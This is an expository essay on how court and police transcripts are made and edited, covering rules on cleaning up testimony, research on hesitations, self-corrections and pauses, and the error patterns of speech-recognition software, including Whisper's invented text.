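A court reporter in New Mexico transcribed a deposition word for word, including every "uh-huh" and interruption. The reporting firm that hired the reporter edited the transcript and sent it out under the reporter's signature. The reporter asked the state's regulator who had the final say. The regulator, the Board Governing the Recording of Judicial Proceedings, answered in *Advisory Opinion 2001-1* (2001), which reproduces several passages before and after the firm's edits.

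In one example, the lawyer began, "Were you able to work at all --" and the witness cut in with "Huh-uh" before the lawyer added "while you were doing that". The firm joined the two halves of the question and put "No" after them. The witness had denied being able to work at all, but the edited version limits that denial to the period the lawyer had in mind.

In another passage, the lawyer was asking where an elbow injury happened and had said "while you were down --" when the witness interrupted with "I was in Belen." The lawyer repeated the town's name and the witness confirmed it. The edited question reads "The elbow occurred while you were down in Belen?" The witness volunteered the town, but the edited transcript makes it look as if the lawyer suggested it.

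The firm said that lawyers mainly want to know whether an answer was yes or no, and that joining broken sentences saves them money. The reporter thought that lawyers should make the record and reporters should simply preserve it. The board found both approaches in use across the country and declined to choose between them, though it warned that joining questions can misrepresent what a witness knew. It said that a reporter may make no material change that would hurt any party, and should certify only transcripts that she has personally produced or had verified under her direction and control. She should also have the last word on edits before she certifies, and the firm may not alter the text afterwards.

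The ban on harmful changes has the same weakness as the federal meaning test, since the reporter has to know whom a change would hurt. In a lawsuit, a change that does not hurt one side may well hurt the other. The rule on responsibility is more useful because the reporter does not have to predict anything. It requires that whoever signs the text has checked it and that the text does not change afterward.

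Witnesses can also correct the record of a deposition under Rule 30(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. If the witness or a party asks before the deposition ends, the witness has 30 days to review the transcript or recording and sign a list of changes "in form or substance", with a reason for each. The officer in charge of the deposition attaches the list to the transcript. The original answers stay in place, so readers can see both the testimony and the changes.

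Courts disagree about how far such changes may go. In *Podell v. Citicorp Diners Club* (1997), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that a witness may change the substance of an answer but held that the original answer remains part of the record. In *Thorn v. Sundstrand Aerospace* (2000), the appeals court in Chicago refused to allow a change that contradicts the transcript unless the change could plausibly be correcting a transcription error, such as a missing "not". This stricter rule makes it harder for a witness to rewrite damaging testimony with a lawyer's help. But it also makes the transcript's accuracy more important, because a witness whose words were misheard must persuade a judge that the reporter made the mistake. An audio recording of the deposition, if one exists, would usually show quickly who was right.

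Many reporters offer a realtime feed, a rough draft of the testimony that software displays on the lawyers' screens within seconds. Federal policy warns that this text may contain errors that change the meaning of testimony, and it bars people from using the feed wherever they need a certified transcript. Each page must carry the label "Realtime Unedited Transcript Only." Texas courts go further and prohibit anyone from citing a rough draft or using it in any way to contradict the certified version.

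California's first-draft rule for AI police reports takes nearly the opposite approach, but the difference is defensible. A garbled phrase in a realtime feed usually comes from the software misreading a keystroke, and the reporter's notes survive to show what she wrote, whereas an AI leaves no such notes. Still, the Texas ban is too broad. If a rough draft contains a sentence missing from the certified transcript, that is a good reason to check the notes or the audio, even if the draft itself proves nothing.

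### How well human reporters hear

All these rules assume that the reporter heard correctly. In *Testifying while Black* (2019), the linguist Taylor Jones and three colleagues tested that assumption for African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. They played recorded sentences by native speakers to 27 court reporters in Philadelphia and asked them to transcribe and then paraphrase each one.

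Certifying organizations require reporters to reach at least 95% accuracy but do not test them on this variety of English. In the study, the reporters got about 83% of the words right, so their error rate was more than three times what certification allows. They transcribed only about 60% of the sentences without a mistake. In nearly a third of the transcriptions, the errors changed who did something, what happened, or when or where. The reporters' paraphrases were correct only about a third of the time. The sentence "He don't be in that neighborhood" means that he is not usually there, but one reporter transcribed it as "We going to be in this neighborhood."

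The test was harder than court work in that the sentences came without context, whereas a reporter in a courtroom knows what the case is about and can ask a witness to repeat an answer. The sample was also small and came from a single city. But the reporters tested were working professionals listening to everyday sentences, and a reporter who thinks she has understood will not ask for a repetition. The paraphrases matter particularly for the federal rule, because a reporter who has misunderstood a sentence cannot judge whether leaving out part of it would change its meaning.

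A fair comparison would therefore test transcription software against certified people on the same speakers and the same audio, because the 95% on their certificates overstates how well they do.

### Who can certify a machine's transcript

The federal rules already let people certify transcripts of proceedings they did not attend. A court may send its audio to an outside firm or individual with suitable credentials, who then signs the certificate. Those provisions do not stop a transcriber from starting with an AI draft. The sample title-page statements include "computer-aided transcription" and "transcription service" but not AI, so a transcriber could follow the rule's examples and describe the method accurately without disclosing the AI draft.

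The New Mexico board's test works well for AI drafts. A person who has played the whole recording against the draft and corrected it has verified the text and can honestly sign. Skimming the draft isn't enough, even if it happens to contain no mistakes. Software can't meaningfully sign, because a court can't question it about what was said or punish it for a false certificate.

The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), which represents stenographers, rejects automated transcripts altogether. In *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it argues that a stenographer witnesses the proceeding, guarantees the chain of custody and answers to a licensing body. Speech recognition may drop a word or replace it with an irrelevant one without indicating the error. The paper also cites research finding that such software made far more errors with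 Black speakers than with white ones. This disparity is a serious problem, but it does not show that a court would do better with a person. The Philadelphia study found that certified reporters also struggle with African American English.

Rule 80 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party prove earlier testimony that was stenographically reported with a transcript certified by the person who reported it. It does not forbid transcripts of audio, which federal policy expressly allows. The association therefore goes too far when it argues that a transcript does not comply with Rule 80 if someone other than the person who recorded the proceeding prepared it.

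The association's argument about capturing testimony is stronger. It describes a family lawyer who lost a domestic violence case because the digital recording of a remote deposition missed 55 pages' worth of testimony. A reporter in the room would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

The strongest argument for AI is that many courts cannot find reporters. According to Verbit's *Court transcript requirements by state* (2026), about 1,100 stenographers retire each year in the United States and only 200 enter the profession. In many places the resulting backlog is months long and delays appeals. Verbit sells AI transcription and has an interest in describing a crisis, just as the NCRA has an interest in protecting its members' work. But the delays do harm prisoners with good appeals, who stay in prison while the court waits for a transcript.

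An AI draft could shorten that wait even if someone checks all of it. The NCRA estimates that an average person takes four hours to transcribe an hour of audio, so a seven-hour day in court would take 28 hours. Someone who checks an AI draft by listening once at normal speed needs seven hours plus time for corrections, and can then honestly certify the transcript. A firm could save most of those seven hours by not listening, and nobody reading the transcript would know. A certificate for an AI-drafted transcript should therefore state whether the signer listened to the whole recording.

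Hageman's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026*, a House bill from March 2026, would set no rules itself but would create a 15-member task force to study the matter and report within 18 months. Among other things, the task force would examine whether the software alters the words of people with accents, dialects or speech impediments. It would also consider whether AI-made court records should carry a visible label, and whether they should list the tool, its version and every change it made, information now missing from the federal title page.

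The membership rules bias the inquiry somewhat. One seat goes to a member of a professional association for court record-making, while nobody who works for or takes money from an AI company may hold any of the 11 non-federal seats. Excluding vendors is reasonable, but the association's members compete with the software, so the same worry about self-interest applies to them.

### Proposed Rule 707

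In 2025 the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted a separate proposal, Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence. It would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert witness and the evidence would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. According to Law360, the evidence would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702, the existing rule for expert testimony. Under that rule, the party offering the testimony must show that it will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Output from "basic scientific instruments" would be exempt.

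It is doubtful that this rule would cover an AI transcript. Any careful listener could type up a clear recording, and courts would not ordinarily call that expert testimony. The *Smith* transcript would probably have fallen outside the rule. The rule would be more likely to cover a transcript of audio too poor for ordinary listeners to follow, or an AI translation of a foreign-language call, because a party would usually need an expert to do the same work. It would not directly affect the official transcript of a trial, which is the court's own record rather than evidence offered by a party.

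The proposal has stalled for now. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), and a trial lawyers' group found it too broad. In June 2026 the Standing Committee, which oversees changes to all federal court rules, decided not to recommend action and sent the draft back for revision and study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether courts need the rule. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the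 judiciary's project on AI rules.

For now, a party who offers an AI transcript in federal court has to satisfy only the general rules of evidence, which include showing that the transcript is what the party claims it is. An opponent who doubts the wording can ask for the recording and should ask who, if anyone, checked the transcript against it.

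## What hedges, self-corrections and pauses tell a reader

Under the federal rule, a court reporter may drop an "um" unless leaving it out could change a statement's meaning. To apply that test, the reporter has to know what an "um" can mean. Psychologists and linguists have studied hesitation since the 1950s, and their findings give good reasons to keep more of it than most transcripts do. The findings also show that a reader can easily read too much into a pause.

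### A notation for how people speak

Conversation analysis is the close study of recorded talk. Its founders, the American sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson, wanted to know how people take turns, answer, disagree and deal with misunderstandings. Ordinary spelling was little use for this, since it cannot show that a speaker broke off in the middle of a word or that the other person waited two seconds before replying. Jefferson devised a set of symbols for timing and delivery, and analysts still use it. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, print this attempt by a speaker called Olive to remember a surname:

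> "Yihknow Mary uh:::: (0.3) oh:: what was it. Uh:: Tho:mpson."

Colons mark a stretched sound, and more colons mean a longer stretch. The number in parentheses is the length of a silence, here three tenths of a second. The full stop after "it" marks a falling pitch, which is why "what was it" has no question mark. "Yihknow" imitates Olive's pronunciation. The system also uses a hyphen to show that the speaker cut a word off, square brackets to show where two people talked at once, and degree signs to enclose quiet speech.

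A clean verbatim transcript would give "You know Mary Thompson." A reader would assume that Olive remembered the name at once, but she had to search for it and found it without help. The difference is trivial in a chat between friends. It would matter more if a suspect had said the sentence about an alleged accomplice, because a suspect who had to search for her surname may not know her well.

Courts could not realistically adopt the whole system, because it takes far longer to type than ordinary text and most lawyers would need training to read it. The imitation spelling is also unfair to speakers, since almost everyone says something like "yihknow" but it looks uneducated on paper. A legal record mainly needs the timed silences and the cut-off words, and neither requires imitation spelling.

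### How people correct themselves

Schegloff and colleagues speak of "repair" rather than "correction" because many of their examples contain no error. In one, Olive is searching for a name. In another, a speaker says "the bell r- the doorbell rang", although "the bell rang" would have been correct. Many real mistakes also go unrepaired.

A repair starts from a trouble source, the bit of talk that someone treats as a problem. The speaker or a listener then initiates the repair by signaling the problem, for instance by cutting a word off or asking "What?" The outcome is usually a correction, though people sometimes give up. One man in the recordings asked "what 'r you so ha- er wuh- unhappy about". The trouble source is "ha-", presumably the start of "happy". The cut-off and the "er" initiate the repair, and "unhappy" completes it.

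Removing the "ha-" loses little, since it was almost certainly a slip of the tongue. But the same editing habit would also remove first versions that an investigator should ask about. In another recording, a speaker explaining why more people would come to an event said that they wouldn't feel obligated "tuh sell", then changed it to "tuh buy". If a man said this in a fraud investigation, he might have picked the wrong word from a familiar pair, or he might have begun to describe what really happened and thought better of it. The investigator would have to ask him, because the words alone can't settle which, but would have no reason to ask if the record showed only "buy".

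A word fragment is weaker evidence than a whole word. One speaker said "the ma- the husbin". He might have started to say "man", meaning the husband, or "mother", since he had just mentioned the parents. A transcriber who completes the fragment is guessing, so the record should show only the sound the speaker made.

The main finding of Schegloff and colleagues is that speakers mostly correct themselves, usually within the same turn. When listeners notice a problem first, they typically point it out and leave the speaker to fix it. They rarely interrupt to do this, and often wait a moment after the speaker has finished, which gives the speaker another chance to notice.

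In one exchange, Ken asked whether Al was there that day, and Dan said yes. Two seconds of silence followed. Roger then asked "He is?" with a laugh, and Dan replied, "Well he was." A tidy record might report only that Dan said Al had been there, which would be true but would omit that Dan first gave a different answer and changed it after Roger doubted him.

In a police interview, the weight a correction deserves could depend on whether someone prompted it. A suspect who changes a time from three o'clock to two without prompting has probably remembered better, but one who changes it after an officer says "I thought it was earlier" may simply have given way. The 1977 paper contains nearly the same exchange between two people deciding whether to phone someone, in which the speaker who had said three answered, "Oh, two. Sorry." A record of a correction therefore needs to include the listener's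 words and any silence before them.

Schegloff and colleagues worked from a large collection of everyday recordings but give no counts, so their paper does not show how often each pattern occurs. Police officers may also challenge suspects more openly than friends challenge each other, because they have less reason to let a mistake pass out of politeness. The structure of a repair should still be recognizable in an interview.

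### Pauses and fillers as signs of certainty

In an experiment by Smith and Clark (1993), 25 students each had a one-to-one conversation in which they answered 40 general knowledge questions, such as in which sport teams compete for the Stanley Cup. Every correct answer was a single word, so students had no sentence to plan and any delay came largely from searching their memory.

In *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, Clark and Fox Tree (2002) report that students who used no filler took an average of 2.23 seconds from the end of the question to the answer. Those who said "uh" took 2.65 seconds, and those who said "um" took 8.83. Before they had finished searching for an answer, the students seemed to know roughly how long the search would take.

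Slow answers are not necessarily unsure ones, so the experiment also needed a measure of certainty that did not depend on how people spoke. Krahmer and Swerts (2005) describe the method, which they also used in the Netherlands, in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*. After the spoken quiz, people go through the same questions again and rate how confident they are that they would recognize the right answer. They then take a multiple-choice test. Smith and Clark found that less certain students tended to take longer to answer and to use fillers, rising intonation and hedges such as "I guess".

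The Dutch study filmed 20 adults and 21 children aged seven or eight. Uncertain adults again used more fillers, longer delays and higher pitch. They also raised their eyebrows and pulled faces, which an audio recording would miss. The children showed the same signs more weakly, and viewers judged the children's certainty less accurately than the adults'. An interviewer should therefore be cautious about treating a child's fluent answer as a confident one.

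Listeners notice these signs. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) repeated the quiz and played the recorded replies to other people, who judged whether each speaker knew the answer. In a further experiment, they edited the recordings so that the reply came after either one second or five. Listeners thought a speaker was less likely to know the answer if it came after five seconds. When the speaker gave no answer, as in "I don't know," the longer delay made listeners think the speaker was more likely to know it. Compared with silent pauses, fillers also made speakers seem less likely to know the answer when they gave one and more likely to know it when they didn't.

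Deleting hesitations from a transcript can mislead readers in opposite directions. If a transcriber removes "um" and a long pause before "Tuesday", the witness looks surer than she sounded. If the transcriber removes them before "I don't know", a witness who was struggling to remember seems to have had nothing to remember, or not to have tried.

These were quizzes, though, and a student who forgets a sport has nothing to fear. A suspect may pause because he is frightened, tired, translating in his head, following his lawyer's advice to think before speaking, or making something up. Schegloff and colleagues add that people generally delay unwelcome replies, such as disagreements, and may have no doubt when they do. A two-second pause before "No, I wasn't there" is worth recording, but it does not show that the suspect was unsure, let alone that he lied.

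### What "uh" and "um" mean

Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are English words, and that speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a longer one. They examined 3,904 fillers in secretly recorded conversations among British adults, mostly academics. A further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29%, and the pauses after "um" were nearly three times as long on average. The choice of filler was much more closely related to the delay after it than to any delay before it, as one would expect if speakers were warning listeners.

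If that is right, a transcriber who deletes an "um" deletes something the speaker told the listener. The psychologist Willem Levelt instead saw a filler as only a symptom of trouble in speaking. The corpus figures do not rule this out, because a more serious problem might automatically produce both a different sound and a longer delay. Brennan and Williams found no evidence that "uh" and "um" differ in meaning.

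In *Fillers as Signals* (2014), people produced many more fillers when they answered questions from a human than from a computer. This favours the signalling account, because the difference is hard to explain if fillers are purely automatic. In a second experiment, having another person present had a small effect but did not explain the large difference. Someone who gives a statement to an automated interviewer may therefore sound more fluent than he would with a detective, without being any more certain.

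This dispute is of limited importance to most people who rely on transcripts, because fillers tend to go with difficulty on either theory, and a reader who cannot see them loses that clue. Differences between speakers limit the clue more. Among 65 speakers whom Clark and Fox Tree compared, the rate ranged from 1.2 to 88.5 fillers per thousand words, with a median of 17.3. In an interview where the suspect speaks 3,000 words, that is about 4 fillers from the least frequent user, 52 from a typical speaker and more than 260 from the most frequent user. One "um" before a key answer may therefore be striking from the first speaker but meaningless from the last. A reader needs to see the fillers in the rest of the interview to tell the difference, so keeping them only in the disputed passage would be misleading.

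A filler can also prompt the listener to supply a missing word. After an interview at a college, an applicant said "now I have to see the u:h" and her interviewer supplied "Tutor to Women Students". If a suspect trails off in the same way and a detective supplies a name, the record must show who said it.

All these studies concern people speaking aloud, so they cannot show whether "hmm" means the same in text that a language model writes.

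### "I don't know" before an answer

People often say "I don't know" to hedge an answer they are about to give. In one of the recordings that Schegloff and colleagues transcribed, Ken said "I d'know if it wz us er what" before remarking that the group seemed to break up once he and Roger had arrived. He was willing to mention what he had noticed but did not want to commit himself on the cause.

An apology can also show that a speaker doubts an answer. When a woman asked a man called Burton what rates he paid, he hesitated, apologized, said he ought to know, and then said, "I think it's about one fifty an hour." A careful editor would probably keep "I think" and "about" because they are part of the answer. The apology comes before it and looks like small talk, so an editor could easily cut it, even though it is the clearest sign that Burton did not trust the figure.

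Suppose an officer asks a suspect when he left a bar, and he replies, "I don't know, about ten." An editor might shorten this to "About ten", which makes a loose estimate firmer, or write that he did not know when he left, which removes his answer. With the second version, if he says at trial in England that he left at about ten, it will look from the record as if he has only just thought of it, and the jury may hold that against him. Writing the reply as "I don't know. About ten." makes it look like a change of mind, while the comma makes it a hedged answer, so the transcriber has to listen to the rhythm.

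A hedge may also have nothing to do with doubt. Schegloff and colleagues found that people often soften their corrections of others with a sign of uncertainty. When Ben told his friends to listen to the pigeons, Bill said, "Quail, I think." Bill may have been unsure or just polite. A nurse who tells a surgeon "I think it was the left leg" may be certain. The transcriber should keep the phrase and let readers who know the situation interpret it.

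### Listeners and readers judge the same suspect

Linguists at Aston University tested whether reading a police interview instead of hearing it changes what people think of the suspect (Deamer and colleagues, 2022, *For the Record*). Thirty adults listened to a three-minute clip of a real interview from a British murder inquiry, and thirty others, matched for age and sex, read a transcript. The researchers made the transcript as detailed as they could while keeping it readable.

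The readers thought the suspect more nervous, more defensive and less cooperative than the listeners did, and were less likely to believe the suspect. When the researchers asked what had influenced them, participants mentioned the consistency of the story, the choice of words, signs of emotion, and hesitations or pauses. English police transcripts do not routinely include signs of emotion, hesitations or pauses.

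The difference in belief was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and, with so many traits compared, could be due to chance. A follow-up makes that unlikely. An overview of the project, also called *For the Record* (Haworth, Tompkinson and colleagues, 2023), reports that 250 people either heard the same clip or read it in one of several versions that showed the pauses differently. Readers were again less likely than listeners to think that the suspect was telling the truth (p < 0.001). They also found the suspect less sincere and more agitated.

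Both experiments used one clip of one person, so a calmer or less sympathetic suspect might produce a different result. They also don't show who judged correctly, because listeners can misjudge a suspect too. But the transcript was not faithful to the recording, even though the researchers had taken unusual care over it.

Tompkinson and Haworth (2025), in *The effect of linguistic detail in police interview transcripts*, found that including features such as pauses, emphasis and laughter in a transcript did not systematically bring readers' impressions closer to those of listeners. The effect depended on which trait people were judging and on the interview's topic. Tompkinson and Haworth still see some scope for including the most noticeable features.

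### Consistency, accuracy and neutrality

Haworth and colleagues studied how one police force in England and Wales makes its transcripts. They checked the official transcripts of 25 suspect interviews and four witness interviews against the recordings, surveyed all nine of the force's transcribers, and held group discussions with transcribers and officers. They recommend that transcripts be consistent, accurate and neutral.

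The main weakness of the force's transcripts was inconsistency. A row of dots could mean silence, overlapping speech, talk that broke off, or a switch from summary to full transcription. Officers interpreted the dots differently, and one had to ask the transcriber what they meant. Transcribers also marked inaudible speech in several ways, including with a row of dots. A defence lawyer who sees dots before a confession therefore cannot tell whether the suspect hesitated, the officer talked over him or the transcriber left something out.

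The words were mostly right, but a few mistakes affected important points. One transcript had "he met someone knew", which might mean someone he knew or someone new. These are opposites, and only the audio could settle which was correct. Accuracy also covers how people spoke. "I never meant it" reads differently depending on whether the suspect was sobbing or laughing. Transcribers left out laughter and crying because they thought including them would be subjective, but Haworth and colleagues rightly answer that leaving them out is a subjective choice too.

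A transcript's layout can undermine its neutrality even when every word is correct. One suspect said that he had no memory of the act, and that if there was enough evidence he would put his hands up and say "yeah I've done it". The transcriber put those last words in a separate box with their own timestamp, so they look like a confession to anyone skimming the page.

The transcribers took their work seriously, but they had no training and little feedback, and nobody routinely checked the results. Training and a checking procedure would address much of this. The researchers had also hoped to publish a standard notation for pauses and similar features, but they concluded that their experiments did not yet support one. That was the honest decision, but transcribers still have no agreed notation for features that readers say influence them.

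### Whether full detail is fair to the speaker

These experiments support a serious objection to keeping every hesitation. A page full of "um"s and timed silences can make an honest person look evasive. *The Role of Fillers* (2010) cites research in which hesitations affected how listeners judged a speaker's honesty, certainty and comfort with the topic. Print may make this worse. Listeners are used to hesitations because fluent speech is rare in conversation, as Clark and Fox Tree point out, but hesitations stand out to readers used to edited prose. However, in one experiment Clark and Fox Tree describe, listeners found speakers more relaxed with their "uh"s and "um"s than when silent pauses replaced them.

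Keeping hesitations in a transcript would also burden some witnesses more than others. Someone who stutters or is speaking a second language may hesitate far more than a confident native speaker without being any less truthful. Removing those hesitations may protect the witness from prejudice.

Removing hedges, self-corrections and pauses from a record can mislead readers, because it makes guesses look like knowledge. But keeping them can mislead readers too, and a court still has to choose one version.

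Uniform notation would help with part of the problem. The transcript could give each symbol one meaning, listed in a key on the first page, and apply the same rules to the officer and the suspect, so that readers see the officer says "um" as well. A measured silence such as "(2.0)" is better than "long pause", which includes a judgment about what counts as long. But even good notation only records what happened, and the findings of Tompkinson and Haworth give little reason to expect that it will lead readers to judge the speaker as listeners do.

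Giving readers access to the audio is better than removing hesitations from the transcript, because hesitations sound more ordinary than they look in writing. In England the recording is already available, but people mostly use the transcript. Courts could require anyone who relies on a written hesitation as a sign of dishonesty to play the recording of that passage first. That would take a few minutes in most cases, and it would protect the hesitant witness while keeping the evidence intact.

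The objection is also much stronger for some features than for others. Hedges and self-corrections affect what the speaker claimed, so they belong in every version. They may make him look less sure because he really was less sure. Most fillers and short pauses affect only how he comes across, so the transcriber can keep them in the full transcript and omit them from a readable copy, with a note about the omission. Long silences before important answers, laughter and tears should appear in both. In borderline cases, such as an "um" before a name, the transcriber should keep the sound.

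| Feature | What it can show | What deletion does |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, such as "maybe" or "I think" | Doubt, an estimate or politeness | Makes the claim sound firmer than it was |
| "I don't know" before an answer | The speaker is offering a guess | Turns the guess into a plain answer; keeping only the hedge removes the answer |
| Self-correction | What the speaker said first, and perhaps a slip or second thoughts | Hides that there was another version to ask about |
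| Cut-off word | That the speaker changed course, and sometimes the word he avoided | Makes the sentence look planned |
| Listener's question or silence before a correction | Whether the speaker changed the answer unprompted | Makes a prompted change look spontaneous |
| "Uh" or "um" | Difficulty remembering or choosing words, or a request for help | Makes an answer look surer and "I don't know" look flatter |
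| Pause before a reply | A memory search, reluctance, fear or careful thought | Makes every reply look immediate |
| Laughter or crying | Emotion, or that a remark was a joke | Can turn a joke into a serious statement |

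## Transcribing speech by machine

Pauses, fillers and self-corrections can inform a reader only if transcription software keeps them. This software now makes few mistakes on clear speech, but those mistakes often read smoothly, so a reader has little reason to check the audio.

### From sound to text

Stoykova, Porter and Beka (2024), in *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, examine how police might transcribe interviews with two freely available speech recognizers, OpenAI's Whisper and Wav2Vec2. Each uses a single neural network to get from audio to text. With the programs that usually surround a recognizer such as Whisper, the process runs roughly as follows:

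1. A program cuts the recording into pieces, often after a voice activity detector has picked out the stretches that contain speech. If the detector classes a murmured "no" as background noise, the word never reaches the recognizer.
2. The first half of the network, the encoder, converts each piece into numbers that represent the sounds. Noise, or two people talking at once, blurs this representation.
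3. The second half, the decoder, writes the text one word or part of a word at a time. Each choice depends on the audio and on the words already written. This lets the decoder tell "their" from "there", but it also pulls unusual speech towards ordinary sentences. Where the audio gives little guidance, the decoder can continue with text that nobody spoke.
4. Other programs may add times and speaker labels. One person's "yeah" can end up in the other person's turn here.
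5. A language model may then rewrite the text to make it easier to read. It normally works from the text alone, so it cannot check whether a repeated word was a stammer or was there for emphasis.

Training data also affects how a model transcribes speech. OpenAI trained Whisper on audio paired with existing text, such as video subtitles and meeting transcripts, without requiring the text to be exact. Subtitlers commonly omit "um" and fix broken sentences, so a model trained on their work will probably do the same. OpenAI trained the third version on a million hours of such material and four million hours transcribed by the second version, which would pass on the second version's tendencies too.

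The last step can also remove meaningful words. *Mind the Pause* (Kumar, Gain and Ekbal, 2026) describes a clean-up system for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. One model tags each word as fluent or disfluent, and a language model uses the tags to write a fluent sentence. Training penalizes the language model for repeating any word tagged as disfluent. Kumar and colleagues count self-corrections as disfluencies, along with fillers. A system trained this way on English would learn to turn "I saw him, no, I saw somebody" into "I saw somebody", which is the deletion an investigator would most want to prevent. The tagging is also unreliable on real speech, where it was right for a whole sentence only 33% of the time in Bengali and 63% in Hindi.

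### Word error rate

Developers usually compare recognizers by word error rate (WER). Someone makes a careful reference transcript by hand, and a program lines up the machine's text with it. The program counts the words that the machine substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

In *Smith*, the transcript had "But" where the suspect said "Do". That is one substitution in eight words, an error rate of 12.5% for the sentence. If the interview ran to 10,000 words and the rest of the transcript was perfect, the overall error rate would be 0.01%, an excellent score even though the one wrong word was the one in dispute.

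The formula gives every word the same weight. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a speaker who says "the metrics". A recognizer that writes "metrics" and one that writes "the mets" both score 50%, though only the second loses the meaning.

The score also depends on how the tester tidies the two texts before comparing them. Testers usually remove punctuation and capitals, and often fillers and unfinished words. Harrington (2024), in *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system*, quotes an emergency call in which the caller says, "Ambu- no, police please." Suppose a recognizer writes only "police please". It has deleted two of the four words in the full reference, so the error rate is 50%. If the tester removes unfinished words first, the rate falls to 33%, and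 if the tester treats the whole correction as noise, it falls to zero. But a score of zero ignores the caller's first thought of an ambulance, which suggests that someone was hurt. Removing only the unfinished word is worse, because without punctuation the call reads "no police please", which could be read as a request not to send police.

Mei and colleagues tested six commercial services on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and with a control group. On speakers with aphasia, Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service with minimal tidying, but significantly worse with extensive tidying. They collected the transcripts in October 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the problem of comparing services remains. A buyer who reads only the best score could choose the wrong product for a court, where the untidied words may matter.

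Current scores are much better on easy material. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports an average error rate of 5.2% across 60 languages on FLEURS, a set of recordings of people reading sentences aloud. At that rate, a 10,000-word interview would contain about 520 errors, and the rate does not show whether they would fall on "the" or on "not". Conversation is also harder to transcribe than speech read aloud.

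Harrington proposes a better measure for criminal cases, based on whether each substituted word could change the meaning. In one of her sample phrases, "packet of gum in the car", writing "a" for "the" or "gun" for "gum" would be one error in six words if we only counted errors. A measure based on meaning would distinguish the two. It takes more work because a person has to judge each error, and two people may disagree, but it is still more useful for a disputed interview.

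### Missing replies and finished sentences

Short words are the most likely to disappear. In *The timing bottleneck*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) ran five widely used speech recognizers on an hour of informal two-person conversation in each of six languages, including English, Korean and Mandarin. In such conversation, about half of all turns begin slightly before the previous one has ended. None of the systems showed any overlap in its output, and they missed up to 15% of all speech as a result.

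Many of the missing words were stand-alone responses such as "mmhm", "oh" and "huh?". Others were small grammatical words and words that open a turn. Liesenfeld and colleagues argue that the stand-alone responses show whether people understand and agree with each other. In a police interview, a suspect's "mmhm" over the end of a question may be his whole answer, and if the transcript omits it, he seems to have said nothing.

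A wrong boundary between speakers can do as much damage. In one English excerpt, Amazon's system dropped a "yeah" and NVIDIA's merged it into the other speaker's turn. Liesenfeld and colleagues then ran a simple program that labels each turn as a question, an agreement and so on. For the eight most common labels, the counts from machine transcripts differed from those from human transcripts by 28% to 47% on average. The program labeled too few turns as agreements and too many as questions when it used machine transcripts. An analyst searching these transcripts for moments when a suspect agreed would therefore miss some.

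Liesenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they tested 2023 systems on difficult recordings, and newer products separate speakers better. But the difficulty comes from how people talk, and an argument between a suspect and two officers would contain plenty of overlapping speech.

Speech recognizers also complete what speakers leave unfinished. Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen (2025), in *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments*, used recorders that young children wore all day and transcribed the adults' speech with Whisper's large model. They checked by hand 200 utterances that a filter had rated as reliable but that Whisper and the human transcriber had written differently. In 84 of them (42%), Whisper had added, changed or removed words in ways that made the sentence more grammatical or complete. Another 66 had only minor differences,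 such as "going to" for "gonna", and 50 were plain mistakes. The 42% covers only mismatches, so the share of all speech that Whisper tidied would be much lower.

One parent said "I just don't think it's fair that" and broke off. Whisper dropped the last word, leaving "I just don't think it's fair", which reads as a finished complaint. That hardly matters in a family chat, but if a witness broke off at the same point, a lawyer would want to ask what she had been about to call unfair, and the transcript would not show that she had stopped mid-sentence. Another utterance began in the middle, with "what I'm thinking", and Whisper changed it to "that's what I'm thinking", which sounds like agreement with something. When two people spoke at once, Whisper usually transcribed the louder one, who in a police interview could well be the officer.

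Kocharov and colleagues know of no straightforward way to make a speech recognizer write exactly what people say while keeping it robust to noise. A recognizer's knowledge of likely sentences helps it transcribe noisy passages, but also leads it to correct speech that made no sense.

### Invented speech

Speech recognizers sometimes write whole phrases with no basis in the audio, which researchers call hallucinations. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper, once in April 2023 and again in early May. They used two runs because invented text often changes from one run to the next, while the transcription of real speech stays much the same. When one speaker talked about bread and peanut butter, the first run added a sentence about a mixing bowl and softened butter, and the second added one about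 egg wash.

A manual check confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true number may be higher, because the method would miss any invention that was the same in both transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the inventions harmful. One speaker retold a story about a boy and an umbrella, and the transcript included an invented passage in which someone "killed a number of people". Other transcripts included invented relatives, illnesses or the phrase "Thank you for watching!", which looks like a leftover from video subtitles.

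Whisper invented words more often for people whose recordings contained more silence. This is a serious problem for interviews, because a long pause before an important answer is one of the main things a transcript should show.

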